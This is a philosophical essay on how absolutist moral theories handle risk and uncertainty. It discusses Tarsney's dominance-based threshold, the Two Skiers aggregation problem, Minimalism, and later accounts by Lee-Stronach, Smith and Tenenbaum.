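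In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney thinks such comparisons are sometimes possible but has no general method for making them between absolutist and consequentialist theories. Some seem easy. For example, killing an innocent person if Kantianism is true seems to matter more than preventing $1,000 of damage to a prosperous stranger's car if utilitarianism is true. It is much less obvious how a lie compares with ten deaths. But dominance requires less information than expected value, since it depends only on the order of the two and not on the size of the difference.

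The problem is smaller for someone torn between two absolutist theories. Tarsney imagines David, who could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people. David does not know whether Thomas is malicious or an innocent threat. He is also unsure which of two theories is true, one that permits killing innocent threats in defence of others and one that forbids it. Both theories have a threshold of .5. Tarsney suggests that David should apply this threshold to the probability that Thomas is innocent *and* the stricter theory is true. If David thinks Thomas is .8 likely to be innocent and independently gives the stricter theory a credence of .6, the probability that killing Thomas would be a violation is .48, just below the threshold.

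### How much a fulfilled duty has to be worth

The argument relies heavily on assigning +∞ to keeping a promise. Suppose instead that keeping a promise earns no credit, so that painting is worth +5 whether or not a promise was made. Painting then has no chance of reaching +20, while the game still has a 1 − *p* chance of doing so, and painting dominates only if the promise is certain. Even at *p* = .99, the principle would allow the ticket-holder to go to the game, however terrible it is to break a promise.

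The threshold depends on how good it is to fulfil a duty and hardly at all on how bad it is to violate one, which is surprising in an argument about constraints. If we replace the −∞ for breaking a promise with +5, the same value as an afternoon of unnecessary painting, painting still dominates at every probability from .5 upwards.

Tarsney says that the argument would be the same if absolutists used a different scale, such as a bare ranking or a lexical scale like the pairs of numbers described earlier. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes infinite values as by far the most common way to model absolutism and lexical scales as the most plausible. But the argument carries over only if the scale puts fulfilled duties above ordinary goods, and a lexical scale may count only violations, as the earlier pairs do. Keeping the promise then scores (0, 5), and going to the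 game when there was no promise scores (0, 20), so painting once again dominates only if it is certain that the promise was made.

It is fairly natural to give someone credit for keeping a promise, but less so for obeying a prohibition. Suppose a friend has a terrible new haircut, and you are unsure whether white lies are absolutely wrong. You can praise the haircut, tell the truth or change the subject. Even if lying is wrong, neither honest option is obligatory, because you could take the other instead. Read strictly, Colyvan, Cox and Steele's second axiom therefore gives neither of them +∞, so neither dominates the lie unless you are certain that lying is wrong. If telling the truth were the only alternative, it would be obligatory, and the threshold would again be one half. But the acceptable risk of wrongdoing should not depend on whether there is a second way to avoid it.

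The obvious repair is to assign +∞ to every act that complies with a duty that applies. Absolutists would then have to say that, if white lies are wrong, changing the subject to avoid telling one is better supported by reasons than any act that merely does a great deal of ordinary good. Some will refuse to say this. Tarsney's dissertation mentions an extreme libertarian view on which morality consists entirely of absolute prohibitions and all acts that obey them are equally choiceworthy. On that view, people who refrain from killing their neighbours do nothing wrong, but they don't achieve anything of supreme value. The argument therefore works better for promises and other positive duties than for prohibitions in general, though it is still plausible for some prohibitions. For example, many people think it is more important to acquit an innocent defendant than to convict a guilty one, which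 is the kind of ranking the argument needs.

### The judge's dilemma

Even where the ranking is plausible, a threshold of one half can be much too lenient. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to punish a defendant who has a .49 probability of being innocent. Punishment is not stochastically dominated, so the principle does not forbid it. Tarsney agrees that a deontologist should not tell the judge to stop worrying because the risk is .49 rather than .51. A threshold near one half may be acceptable for white lies, but dominance gives the same threshold for punishing the innocent. Finite weights don't help, because making one violation a hundred times worse than another leaves the order of the results unchanged.

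In his dissertation, Tarsney notes one exception for duties that are not absolute, since other reasons are more likely to outweigh a weak duty than a strong one. If there is a .2 chance that something outweighs the promise to Petunia, going to the game is wrong with probability .8*p*, which reaches one half only when *p* is .625. This raises the acceptable risk for weak duties without lowering it for strong ones, so it does not help with the judge's case.

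One of Tarsney's replies is that the results may not be so bad, because if consequentialist reasoning decides the cases below the threshold, deontologists will do no worse in those cases than the best form of consequentialism would. This may reassure someone who finds consequentialism nearly right, but absolutists usually reject consequentialism because of cases like punishing the innocent.

Tarsney's main reply is that one half is only a minimum requirement. Avoiding dominated options is one requirement of rationality, and there may be others that demand more caution, at least for the gravest constraints. Whatever those turn out to be, an act is permissible only if the agent thinks it more likely than not that it violates no constraint. (In a footnote, Tarsney adds that background uncertainty, which affects the value of all the options alike, can bring the threshold much lower.)

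The minimum is useful, but it leaves most of the original problem unsolved. Dominance justifies only a threshold of one half, so a deontologist who thinks that the judge should acquit at a .1 probability of innocence needs a further principle to explain why the threshold is .1 rather than .05 or .2. Tarsney may not think there is such a principle, since the paper tentatively suggests that avoiding dominated options is the *only* requirement of rational choice under uncertainty. If so, a judge who punishes a defendant with a .49 probability of innocence is not irrational.

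Tarsney accepts that deontologists will find it hard to answer this objection completely. Intuitively, the force of a constraint should depend on both how likely a violation is and how serious it would be. An expected-value theory combines the two, but Tarsney has already set it aside. Those who reject such a theory will have to accept some counterintuitive verdicts.

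## What happens when several risks are combined

A threshold determines which individual risks people may take, but small risks add up when someone takes several. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a case about two skiers.

### Two skiers

Two skiers are heading down a mountain along different paths. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills a different group of ten innocent people unless you shoot that skier. You accept a moral theory that requires you to kill culpable aggressors in defence of others but absolutely prohibits killing innocent threats, who endanger people through no fault of their own. The skiers may be trying to kill the people below, or they may not know anyone is there.

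Suppose the threshold is one half and each skier has a .4 chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot carries an acceptable risk, so it seems you ought to shoot Skier 1 and ought to shoot Skier 2. But the chance that both are aggressors is .6 × .6 = .36. If you shoot both, you have a .64 chance of killing at least one innocent person, so it seems you ought not to shoot both.

This appears to violate agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do P and ought to do Q, you ought to do both. Huemer describes a bomb-disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off if she cuts both. He therefore restricts the principle to acts that are each appropriate *whether or not* the agent also does the other. The two shots meet this condition, because shooting one skier doesn't affect what happens when you shoot the other.

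The same problem arises wherever the threshold is set. If each skier's chance of innocence is *p*, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 2*p* − *p*², which is larger than *p* unless *p* is 0 or 1. For any threshold, there are values of *p* below it for which 2*p* − *p*² is above it. When the threshold is one half, these are the values between about .29 and .5.

Huemer notes that many absolutists, including Anscombe and Nozick, would not agree that killing an innocent threat is wrong, so he prefers the example of criminal punishment. A court that convicts without being certain of guilt takes a small risk of punishing an innocent person each time, and a system of such courts is virtually certain to punish some innocent people. If it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent, it seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish innocent people.

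The problem also arises in reverse, for goods that outrank all others. Suppose producing an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief, and two struggling artists each need $10,000. If each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, then each gift, taken separately, is a mistake, and the money should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so you ought to support both.

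### Adding up the risks

One response is to apply the threshold to all of an agent's actions combined. Patrick Hawley proposed in 2008 that agents first eliminate any option whose chance of a violation is above the threshold, then choose among the rest by some other rule. This rules out shooting both skiers, so you may shoot only one, even though the other is no more likely to be innocent.

Huemer objects that hardly any criminal justice system could meet this standard. Suppose the threshold is one half and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below .0005, a thousandth of the threshold. At that level, the total risk would still pass one half after about 1,400 convictions. It is also unclear whose acts should count. If other people's acts count, each jury must demand stronger proof as other juries convict more defendants. If only one's own acts count, a jury that has already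 convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of guilt in its next case, while a new jury would need to be only 95% sure.

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, adds a case in which the agent cannot simply refrain from acting. A doctor has to treat thirty patients, each with drug A or drug B. For each patient, there is a .9 chance that A would cure and B would harm, and a .1 chance of the opposite. Drug A is clearly better for every patient, but the chance that it suits all thirty is .9³⁰, or about .04. Even a threshold as lenient as .95 therefore rules out giving everyone A. Every other combination of drugs is even more likely to harm someone, so the rule eliminates all the doctor's options.

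Aboodi, Borer and Enoch instead count risk separately for each potential victim. They defend the threshold view for constraints based on individuals' entitlement to object. Each skier can object to a .4 risk of being wrongly shot, but nobody faces a risk of .64, because the two skiers together are not a further person with rights. On their view, you may therefore shoot both. Courts may likewise convict thousands of people, so long as each defendant is likely enough to be guilty.

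Lee-Stronach points out that this reply works only for duties to particular people. If the duty is to avoid harming an innocent person, whoever that is, the relevant number is again .64. Even for duties to particular people, the conflict returns when one person faces several risks. Huemer makes this objection, as do Jackson and Smith in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016). In Lee-Stronach's version, a patient has three life-threatening conditions, and the treatment for each might harm her. If each treatment has a .3 chance of harming her and the threshold is one half, the doctor may give any one of them, but the chance that all three together harm her at least once is 1 − .7³, or about .66. Such cases are less common than cases with many victims, so the reply still makes some progress.

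Huemer's other objection is more damaging. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a soldier, Joe, can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- Joe can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- Joe can bomb a building that contains 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent non-combatants.
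- Joe can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent non-combatants.

If we count risk per victim, shooting the brother is the only option Joe must rule out, because no resident of the ten cities faces a risk above 10%. A defender could add a limit on the total chance of killing someone innocent, but that limit would again forbid shooting both skiers.

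### One choice at a time

Tarsney's solution is a principle he calls Minimalism, which holds that prospects determine only the status of options within a single choice. A combination of options from different choices gets its status, if it has one, from the status of its parts and the logic of obligation. If you ought to shoot Skier 1 and ought to shoot Skier 2, and obligations agglomerate, then you ought to shoot both. The .64 chance of killing an innocent person does not count against shooting both, because it is the risk of the two choices combined.

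A constraint against lying forbids you to lie now even to prevent yourself from telling five equally wrong lies later. Tarsney infers that deontologists evaluate each choice separately, and that their theories assign no degree of choiceworthiness to combinations of choices. On this view, a combination has no prospect, so it makes no sense to ask whether another combination dominates it.

Tarsney describes this argument as very rough, and it leaves a gap. Someone can refuse to tell one lie now that would prevent five later and still think that a life with five lies is worse than a life with one. The total can therefore matter to which risks they should take, even if they refuse to do wrong to improve it.

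Jackson and Smith give a second version of the case, in which you are a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a .64 chance of killing someone innocent. It would be odd if it were permissible to kill both skiers only by using two bullets.

Tarsney replies that you still face two choices, whether to kill Skier 1 and whether to kill Skier 2, even if you carry both out with one movement. He compares a case called the Buttons of Wrongness, in which a mad ethicist lets you press one of four buttons. The red button sends a friend a white lie about his new haircut, the green button steals $1,000 from a large corporation for the charity GiveDirectly, the yellow button does both, and the blue does neither. You press only one button, but you have to decide about both the lie and the theft, and it is natural to consider each on its own merits. The comparison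 is persuasive, and it means the number of bullets does not matter as long as you could shoot the skiers separately.

In a third version, you can only kill both skiers with one bullet or leave them both alone and let twenty people die. Tarsney assumes that killing an aggressor and an innocent person together still violates the constraint. Since there is only one choice, the risk of violating it is .64, and you may not shoot. This doesn't violate agglomeration, because you no longer have the option of shooting either skier alone. But if someone gave you a second bullet and a clear line of fire to each skier, you could permissibly kill both with the first bullet and never use the second. Tarsney calls this conclusion "extremely counterintuitive" and accepts it as a drawback of Minimalism.

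The ability to shoot separately would matter for a better reason if the duty to stop aggressors were also absolute. You would then have to shoot the aggressors and nobody else. With a .4 chance that each skier is innocent, shooting both has a .36 chance of being exactly right, shooting only Skier 1 has a .24 chance, as does shooting only Skier 2, and shooting neither has a .16 chance. Shooting both would be the best option even if you evaluated the whole decision as one choice. If you could only shoot both or neither, shooting neither would be right if at least one skier was innocent, which has a probability of .64. The verdict would therefore change even without Minimalism. But deontologists usually think the duty to rescue people is weaker than the duty not to kill them, and in Two Skiers only the ban on killing is absolute.

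### What counts as one choice

Minimalism needs a way to count choices. Tarsney has no worked-out account and concedes in a footnote that this may prove fatal. He tentatively suggests that choices correspond to degrees of freedom in what the agent can bring about. In the original case, you can independently control whether each skier dies, so you have two choices, however many bullets you use. If you can only kill both skiers or neither, you have one choice.

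It is unclear how to apply this suggestion when control is only partly independent. Suppose that Skier 2 is directly behind Skier 1, so that a soft bullet would kill only Skier 1 while a hard bullet would kill both. You can kill neither, Skier 1 alone, or both, but not Skier 2 alone. If you face two choices, you may kill both skiers, since each has only a .4 chance of being innocent. If you face one choice among three options, you may not kill both, since the risk of killing at least one innocent person is .64. Degrees of freedom do not obviously settle whether you face one choice or two.

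Lee-Stronach discusses a similar question about the patient with three conditions. We could describe the doctor as giving three drugs or one course of treatment. A theory of how to divide up actions might favour one description, but adopting such a theory only to avoid the conflict would be ad hoc.

Tarsney also shows that judging acts separately can give an agent a reason to split them up. A donor might think that each additional headache cured matters less than the last, so that no number of cured headaches is as important as saving a life. If the count starts again with every donation, giving $1,000 to a headache charity in instalments has more moral value than giving it all at once, even though it cures the same headaches. Similarly, under minimalism, an agent who may not impose a large risk in one choice may impose the same risk through several smaller ones.

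### From a small risk to a certain killing

Tarsney argues that absolutists will face some drawback of this kind whether or not they accept Minimalism. He uses a sorites, an argument that moves by small steps from a claim nearly everyone accepts to one the opponent rejects. His Anti-Absolutist Sorites has eight premises. The first is that a certain act is permissible, and each later one is that if the previous conduct is permissible, so is the next.

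| Premise | Permissible conduct | Cost of denying the premise |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | One agent runs a .01 risk of killing an innocent person, to save ten people for certain. | Morality forbids almost everything, or gives uncertain people no guidance. |
| P2 | A thousand agents each do this without coordinating, with different people at risk and different people saved. | Tarsney can think of no reasonable way to deny it. |
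| P3 | One agent does it a thousand times during her life. | She may be forbidden a risk that others may take, because she has used up her lifetime budget. |
| P4 | She does all thousand at once. (Tarsney makes her an alien with a thousand fingers, each on a button.) | Permissibility depends on how close together the acts are. |
| P5 | She uses a master button that has the same effect as pressing all thousand. | Permissibility depends on the number of physical movements. |
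| P6 | She presses the master button when there are no individual buttons. | Permissibility depends on whether the same movement results from one choice or many. |
| P7 | She presses it when exactly ten of the thousand targets are sure to be innocent. | She may be almost certain to kill innocent people, but not completely certain. |
| P8 | She presses it knowing who the ten are. | She may kill innocent people only if she does not know which ones they are. |

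The conclusion is that one may kill ten innocent people for certain in order to save 10,000, so absolutism is false.

From P2 to P6, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 1 − .99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about .99996, as Tarsney states. Sixty-nine such acts are enough to raise this chance above one half. In P7 the chance rises to 1, but the expected number of innocent deaths is ten throughout.

Someone who applies the threshold to whole sequences of acts will deny P3, or P2 if other people's acts count, and will face Huemer's objections about juries. A Minimalist accepts everything up to P5, because the agent with a thousand individual buttons makes a thousand choices, each with a risk of .01. With only the master button, she makes one choice with a risk of .99996, so the Minimalist denies P6. Tarsney thinks P6 is the least implausible premise for an absolutist to deny, but he admits that the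 number of choices seems as irrelevant as the timing or the number of movements. The idea that deontologists evaluate each choice separately favours P6, so the case for denying it is no stronger than the rough argument for Minimalism.

Some absolutists will prefer to deny P7 because they think certainty makes a moral difference. They might appeal to Tenenbaum, who holds that deontological rules apply mainly to intentional acts and that risk changes which act a person performs. On this view, killing ten people might be a different act from running a risk of killing people. But the agent in P6 is already .99996 certain that she will kill someone innocent, so in the ordinary sense she knows it, and she might kill far more than ten. If this knowledge changes which act she performs, it does so before P7, so Tenenbaum's view gives a better reason to deny P6 or an earlier claim than to deny P7.

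The argument is easier to resist at P8, at least for those who count risk per victim. In P7, each of the thousand targets still has only a .01 chance of being innocent. Once the agent knows which ten are innocent, each of those ten has a much stronger objection to being killed. Criminal law makes a similar distinction, since a society may run courts that it knows will convict some innocent people, but a judge may not convict a defendant they know is innocent.

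Tarsney finds it extremely implausible that the agent is allowed to kill the ten as long as she carefully avoids learning who they are. A defender could answer that she has a duty to find out if she can. But if she can't, the defender has to let her make a single choice that is certain to kill ten innocent people. Joe makes such a choice when he lets a computer pick a city. An absolutist who accepts this can still forbid killing anyone known to be innocent, but can no longer forbid every act that is certain to kill innocent people. They do avoid the odd result about the unused bullet, because each skier's risk is .4 whether or not you could shoot the skiers separately.

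## Later accounts of duties under risk, 2018 to 2026

A threshold of one half is too lenient for grave wrongs, but background uncertainty (uncertainty that affects the value of all one's options alike) can make the threshold much stricter.

Tarsney develops the idea in *Exceeding Expectations*, which he first posted in 2018 and was still revising in August 2020. He defends the view that, under uncertainty, rationality requires only that we avoid dominated options. His CV of August 2025 lists a later paper on the subject, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

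### How background uncertainty creates dominance

Suppose you can do nothing, or take a gamble with a .5 chance of saving two lives and a .5 chance of causing one death. The gamble is better in expectation but does not dominate, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss. Now suppose you care about the total value in the world and are unsure how much exists independently of your choice. Each option's value is then this background value plus whatever your act adds or takes away.

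For any level of total value, the gamble raises the total to that level if it succeeds and the background was up to two lives short. It drops the total below that level if it fails and the background was less than one life above it. If nearby background values are about equally likely, the first outcome is about twice as likely as the second, so the gamble makes reaching the level more likely. If this holds for every level, the gamble dominates. Tarsney shows that it holds if the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over a range of three lives.

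A normal distribution fails this test because its tails shrink faster and faster. Tarsney's results therefore concern backgrounds whose tails shrink no faster than exponentially. In one example, you are 95% sure the background is within 500 lives of your central estimate. If the gamble has a .5 chance of causing a death, it is better in expectation when its chance of saving two lives is above .25, and it dominates when that chance is above about .25226.

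But with the same background, the choice might be between saving one life for certain and taking a long shot at saving an enormous number. If the long shot's chance of success is below about .006, it does not dominate, however large the number, so you may save the one. A wider background lowers this cut-off, but never to zero.

### What happens to the threshold for duties

A footnote to Tarsney's 2018 paper lists three consequences for duties. First, we need to assume only that violating a duty is bad or that complying with it is good, not both. Second, the threshold can be as close to zero as you like if the background is uncertain enough. Third, the threshold is higher when the safe option requires a greater sacrifice and lower when the violation is more serious.

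Tarsney does not derive these results, and nobody else seems to have published a derivation for constraints. With an exponential-tailed background, though, the calculation is short. Painting Petunia's house is worth +5 and the game +20. Suppose that keeping the promise earns no credit and breaking it is infinitely bad. Without background uncertainty, painting dominates only if the promise is certain. With it, the game has a head start of 15 towards any level of total value, but only if there was no promise. In an exponential tail of scale ρ, a head start of 15 multiplies the chance of reaching a high level by e^(15/ρ), and it helps less elsewhere. Painting therefore dominates when (1 − *p*) × e^(15/ρ) is at most 1, or

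*p* ≥ 1 − e^(−15/ρ).

For the background in Tarsney's example, ρ is about 167 and the threshold is .086. The threshold is the same if keeping the promise is infinitely good and breaking it is not bad at all. If both assumptions hold, it falls to .042.

The next table gives the threshold for violations of different seriousness, still with no credit for keeping the promise. The columns show how much worse breaking the promise is than painting.

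| | 20 worse | 200 worse | 2,000 worse | Infinitely worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background uncertainty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% range of ±500 | .45 | .12 | .086 | .086 |
| 95% range of ±5,000 | .43 | .074 | .013 | .0089 |
| Expected value | .43 | .070 | .0074 | 0 |

The threshold also depends on the value of the game. If the game were worth +35, the threshold for an infinitely bad violation with the ±500 background would rise from .086 to .16.

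These numbers are much more plausible for a judge than one half, and they make a trivial promise less demanding than a grave one. But it is odd for a duty to Petunia to depend on how unsure you are about the rest of the world, and Tarsney admits that this initially seems implausible. His case for background uncertainty is also aimed at people who give some weight to the total value in the world. Many deontologists do, since they accept a duty to help others, but those who think only about their own duties may not.

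For absolutists, this solution may be worse than the problem it addresses. Tarsney thinks ±500 lives is far too narrow a range for anyone who cares about the world's total value. If the range is ±5 million lives, and giving up a drive to the airport is as bad as losing a thousandth of a life, the same formula requires an absolutist to stay at home when the risk of killing a pedestrian is above about six in ten billion. That is hardly more livable than the Jansenists' rule. Deontologists who give duties finite weights avoid this problem because their thresholds approach those given by expected value.

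### Ignoring very small risks

On a lexical scale, even a tiny difference in risk is decisive. An absolutist who wants to drive to the airport could avoid this problem by ignoring very small risks. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) takes this approach, leaving any outcome below a certain probability out of the decision. The cut-off may vary with the moral stakes and the time available. If driving to a pharmacy has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, and that is below the cut-off, one may drive there to buy painkillers for a friend.

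Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, adopts both ideas but finds a problem with the cut-off. Suppose we take one pill at random from ten million that look the same. Ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers, and the cut-off is one in five million. If we treat being poisoned as one outcome, its probability is one in a million and we must take it into account. If we treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million and we may ignore them all. If we also separate the painkillers, every outcome falls below the cut-off and we have nothing left to calculate with.

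Lee-Stronach had anticipated the last difficulty and proposed comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. This rule always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones we ignore.

Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and working brakes would need explaining, whereas picking a poisoned pill at random from the pile would not, even if only one pill in ten million were poisoned. One may therefore ignore the crash but not the poison, although they are equally improbable. Dividing the poisoning into separate outcomes, one for each poisoned pill, does not make the risk negligible, because picking a particular poisoned pill needs no more explanation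 than picking any of them. After setting aside abnormal outcomes, one uses ordinary probabilities for the rest of the calculation.

Smith's view permits a small risk only if the bad outcome would also be strange enough to need explaining, so it suits accidents better than promises. People often half forget their promises, so a forgotten promise to Petunia would need little explanation even if it were quite improbable. If the ticket-holder cannot ignore that possibility, the lexical scale forbids going to the game even at a probability of .01 or .001.

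Barrington identifies a problem with a similar combination in population ethics, where some philosophers hold that the best goods outrank any amount of lesser ones. If these philosophers also ignore small probabilities, they must sometimes prefer near-certain hell for arbitrarily many people to near-certain heaven for arbitrarily many.

### Limiting how much good can count

Absolutists can also keep ordinary expected utility and set an upper limit on the value of doing good. Lazar and Lee-Stronach defend absolutism this way in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), and Smith groups Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020) with them.

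Suppose that killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, and that saving *n* lives is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 9), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. Saving one life is worth 10 and justifies up to a 1% risk of killing someone innocent. Saving nine is worth 50 and justifies up to a 5% risk. No number of lives justifies a 10% risk, let alone a certain killing. For a lesser wrong worth −200, the limit would be 50%. Unlike the dominance argument without background uncertainty, this approach sets stricter limits for graver duties. The choice of 100 and 1,000 still has to be explained.

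The drawback is that later lives count for less. Smith objects that this places different values on the wellbeing of different people. The lower weight also affects the case of the two skiers, each of whom will kill ten people unless you shoot. If each has a 5% chance of being innocent, shooting one gains 52.6 at an expected loss of 50. Shooting the other as well gains only another 16.3, with the same expected loss. So you may save either group but not both, even though the groups are the same size and the skiers are equally likely to be innocent.

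Lee-Stronach gives a reason for the ceiling in *Morality, Uncertainty*. The value of doing good may depend on not doing wrong, much as Kant thought that happiness is good only in a person with a good will. Torturing a child to make a population happy would then have little or no value as beneficence. A rescuer who wrongs nobody could still give full weight to every life saved.

I find this attractive in cases of certainty, but it is harder to apply under risk. If good loses its value only when a wrong actually occurs, a large enough good can justify almost any risk. Suppose killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, and each life saved is worth 10 as long as nobody innocent dies. A 99% risk of killing someone then has an expected value of −990, which is outweighed by a 1% chance of saving ten thousand people without wrongdoing, worth 1,000. To block this, the ceiling must apply whenever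 an act *might* be wrong. Nearly every act might be wrong, so the ceiling would apply to nearly every rescue.

### Lee-Stronach's impossibility results

*Morality, Uncertainty* also asks which kinds of absolutism can cope with risk at all. One kind, Option Absolutism, makes a prohibition depend only on the act's own prospect, whatever the alternatives are. Lee-Stronach argues that no such theory can meet four conditions together:

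- Every act with a moral property is either permissible or impermissible.
- Some acts that might violate a constraint are permissible.
- Some acts that are not certain to violate one are absolutely impermissible.
- Morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations are equally permissible.

The proof generalises the problem of the two skiers. By the second condition, some risks are permissible, but enough of them together amount to a prospect that the theory prohibits. This contradicts the fourth condition, which requires the same verdict on a course of action as on the acts that compose it. A formal version in the appendix adds a fifth condition, that each moral property contributes to an act's value independently of the others.

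Tarsney's Minimalism judges only single choices by their prospects, so it in effect rejects the fourth condition as the proof uses it. Lee-Stronach considers this response, which privileges one level for describing acts, and asks for a non-ad hoc reason to privilege that level. Tarsney's suggestion that choices correspond to degrees of freedom is an unfinished attempt to give such a reason.

Dominance reasoning also gives guidance in forced choices where a fixed threshold gives none. Suppose a driver's brakes have failed and the driver can only swerve left, with a .8 chance of killing an innocent person, or right, with a .7 chance. A fixed threshold of one half forbids both options. If they are otherwise alike, swerving right dominates, so the driver should swerve right.

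An endnote in Lee-Stronach's paper cites Tarsney's view as an example of a threshold that varies with the context. Lee-Stronach regards such views as a covert form of Relational Absolutism, on which a prohibition depends partly on the other available acts. The description is fair, but it is a weak objection to Tarsney's theory, because there the alternatives affect only what an uncertain person ought to do, not whether an act *objectively* violates a constraint.

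This endnote is one of very few direct responses to Tarsney's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which Tarsney co-wrote, discusses thresholds for constraints, but its main text does not mention the argument.

Lee-Stronach concludes that absolutism survives, because both the lexical scale and the ceiling on good satisfy all the conditions. For the lexical scale, this result is weak. The second condition requires only that *some* risky act be permissible, which is true whenever every alternative is at least as risky, so a lexical theory can satisfy it and still forbid the drive to the pharmacy.

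### Tenenbaum's case against multiplying

All these proposals except Tarsney's multiply probabilities by values at some stage. Tenenbaum argued in 2017 that deontologists have no reason to do so. He accepts that probability matters. For example, a driver carrying food to a famine may cut across farmland at harvest time, when children are kept away, but not in the school holidays, when they may be running about unseen. It follows that more risk can never make such a drive more acceptable, but not that the wrongness of the drive is the badness of killing a child multiplied by the chance of it.

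Multiplying a value by its probability makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of that value as possible, as an investor does with money. Deontologists of the kind Tenenbaum defends do not follow their rules in order to produce anything. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, an act with a .3 chance of being a lie need not express three tenths as much disrespect as a lie does, and it may express none.

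This objection does not apply to Tarsney's principle, since stochastic dominance never multiplies a value by a probability. But another of Tenenbaum's examples is also a problem for dominance. Three people are drowning in a bay to your left and three in a bay to your right, and you can reach only one bay. Your chance of arriving in time is .97 on the left and .98 on the right. Tenenbaum thinks you may ignore so small a difference and toss a coin, to give each group a fair chance. If only the number of lives saved matters, going right stochastically dominates both going left and tossing the coin, so Tarsney's principle rules out the toss. Tarsney could answer that fairness has value too, in which case the toss is no longer dominated. That seems right to me, but then the principle gives no verdict until someone has decided how much fairness is worth.

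Tenenbaum also doubts that a tiny difference in risk can by itself make a forbidden act permissible. Suppose you may not shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further from the bystander lowers the risk very slightly. It would be strange if that made the shot permissible, but any sharp threshold implies that such a small change sometimes does. Tenenbaum instead treats seriously endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk as different kinds of act, with a vague boundary between them. An agent near the boundary then has no clear answer, which is the difficulty Tarsney's threshold was supposed to remove.

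### People unsure which theory is true

Most of these accounts assume that the person deciding already accepts absolute duties. But Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie, gives absolutism a credence of only .01. Baker (2024) examines several ways to prevent such a small credence from determining the whole decision, including bounded values, greater aversion to risk, and putting different theories on a common scale. The kind of ceiling described above is less useful to Doug than to a committed absolutist, because he cannot put a ceiling on every theory he considers possible.

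Another remedy is for Doug to ask how much he would want to avoid lying if absolutism were true, rather than how much value absolutism assigns to a lie. Suppose his answer is 500, and he is otherwise indifferent. The lie then has an expected value of 0.01 × (−500) + 0.99 × 9.99, or about 4.9, against 0 for silence, so he should lie. This avoids the infinity, but an absolutist will object that someone who would trade off a lie has not really imagined absolutism being true.

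Stochastic dominance lets Doug choose either option when there is no background uncertainty, but adding such uncertainty can make the fanatical option, silence, compulsory. If his background has exponential tails and a 95% range of ±500 lives, silence dominates once his credence in absolutism reaches about .029, so with a credence of .01 he may still lie. If the range is ±5,000 lives, the threshold falls to about .003, and with the same credence he must stay silent and let ten people die. Lying dominates instead if he gives equal credence to a theory on which letting the ten die is absolutely wrong, because the infinite values then occur with equal probability on both sides and lying is better in every remaining case.
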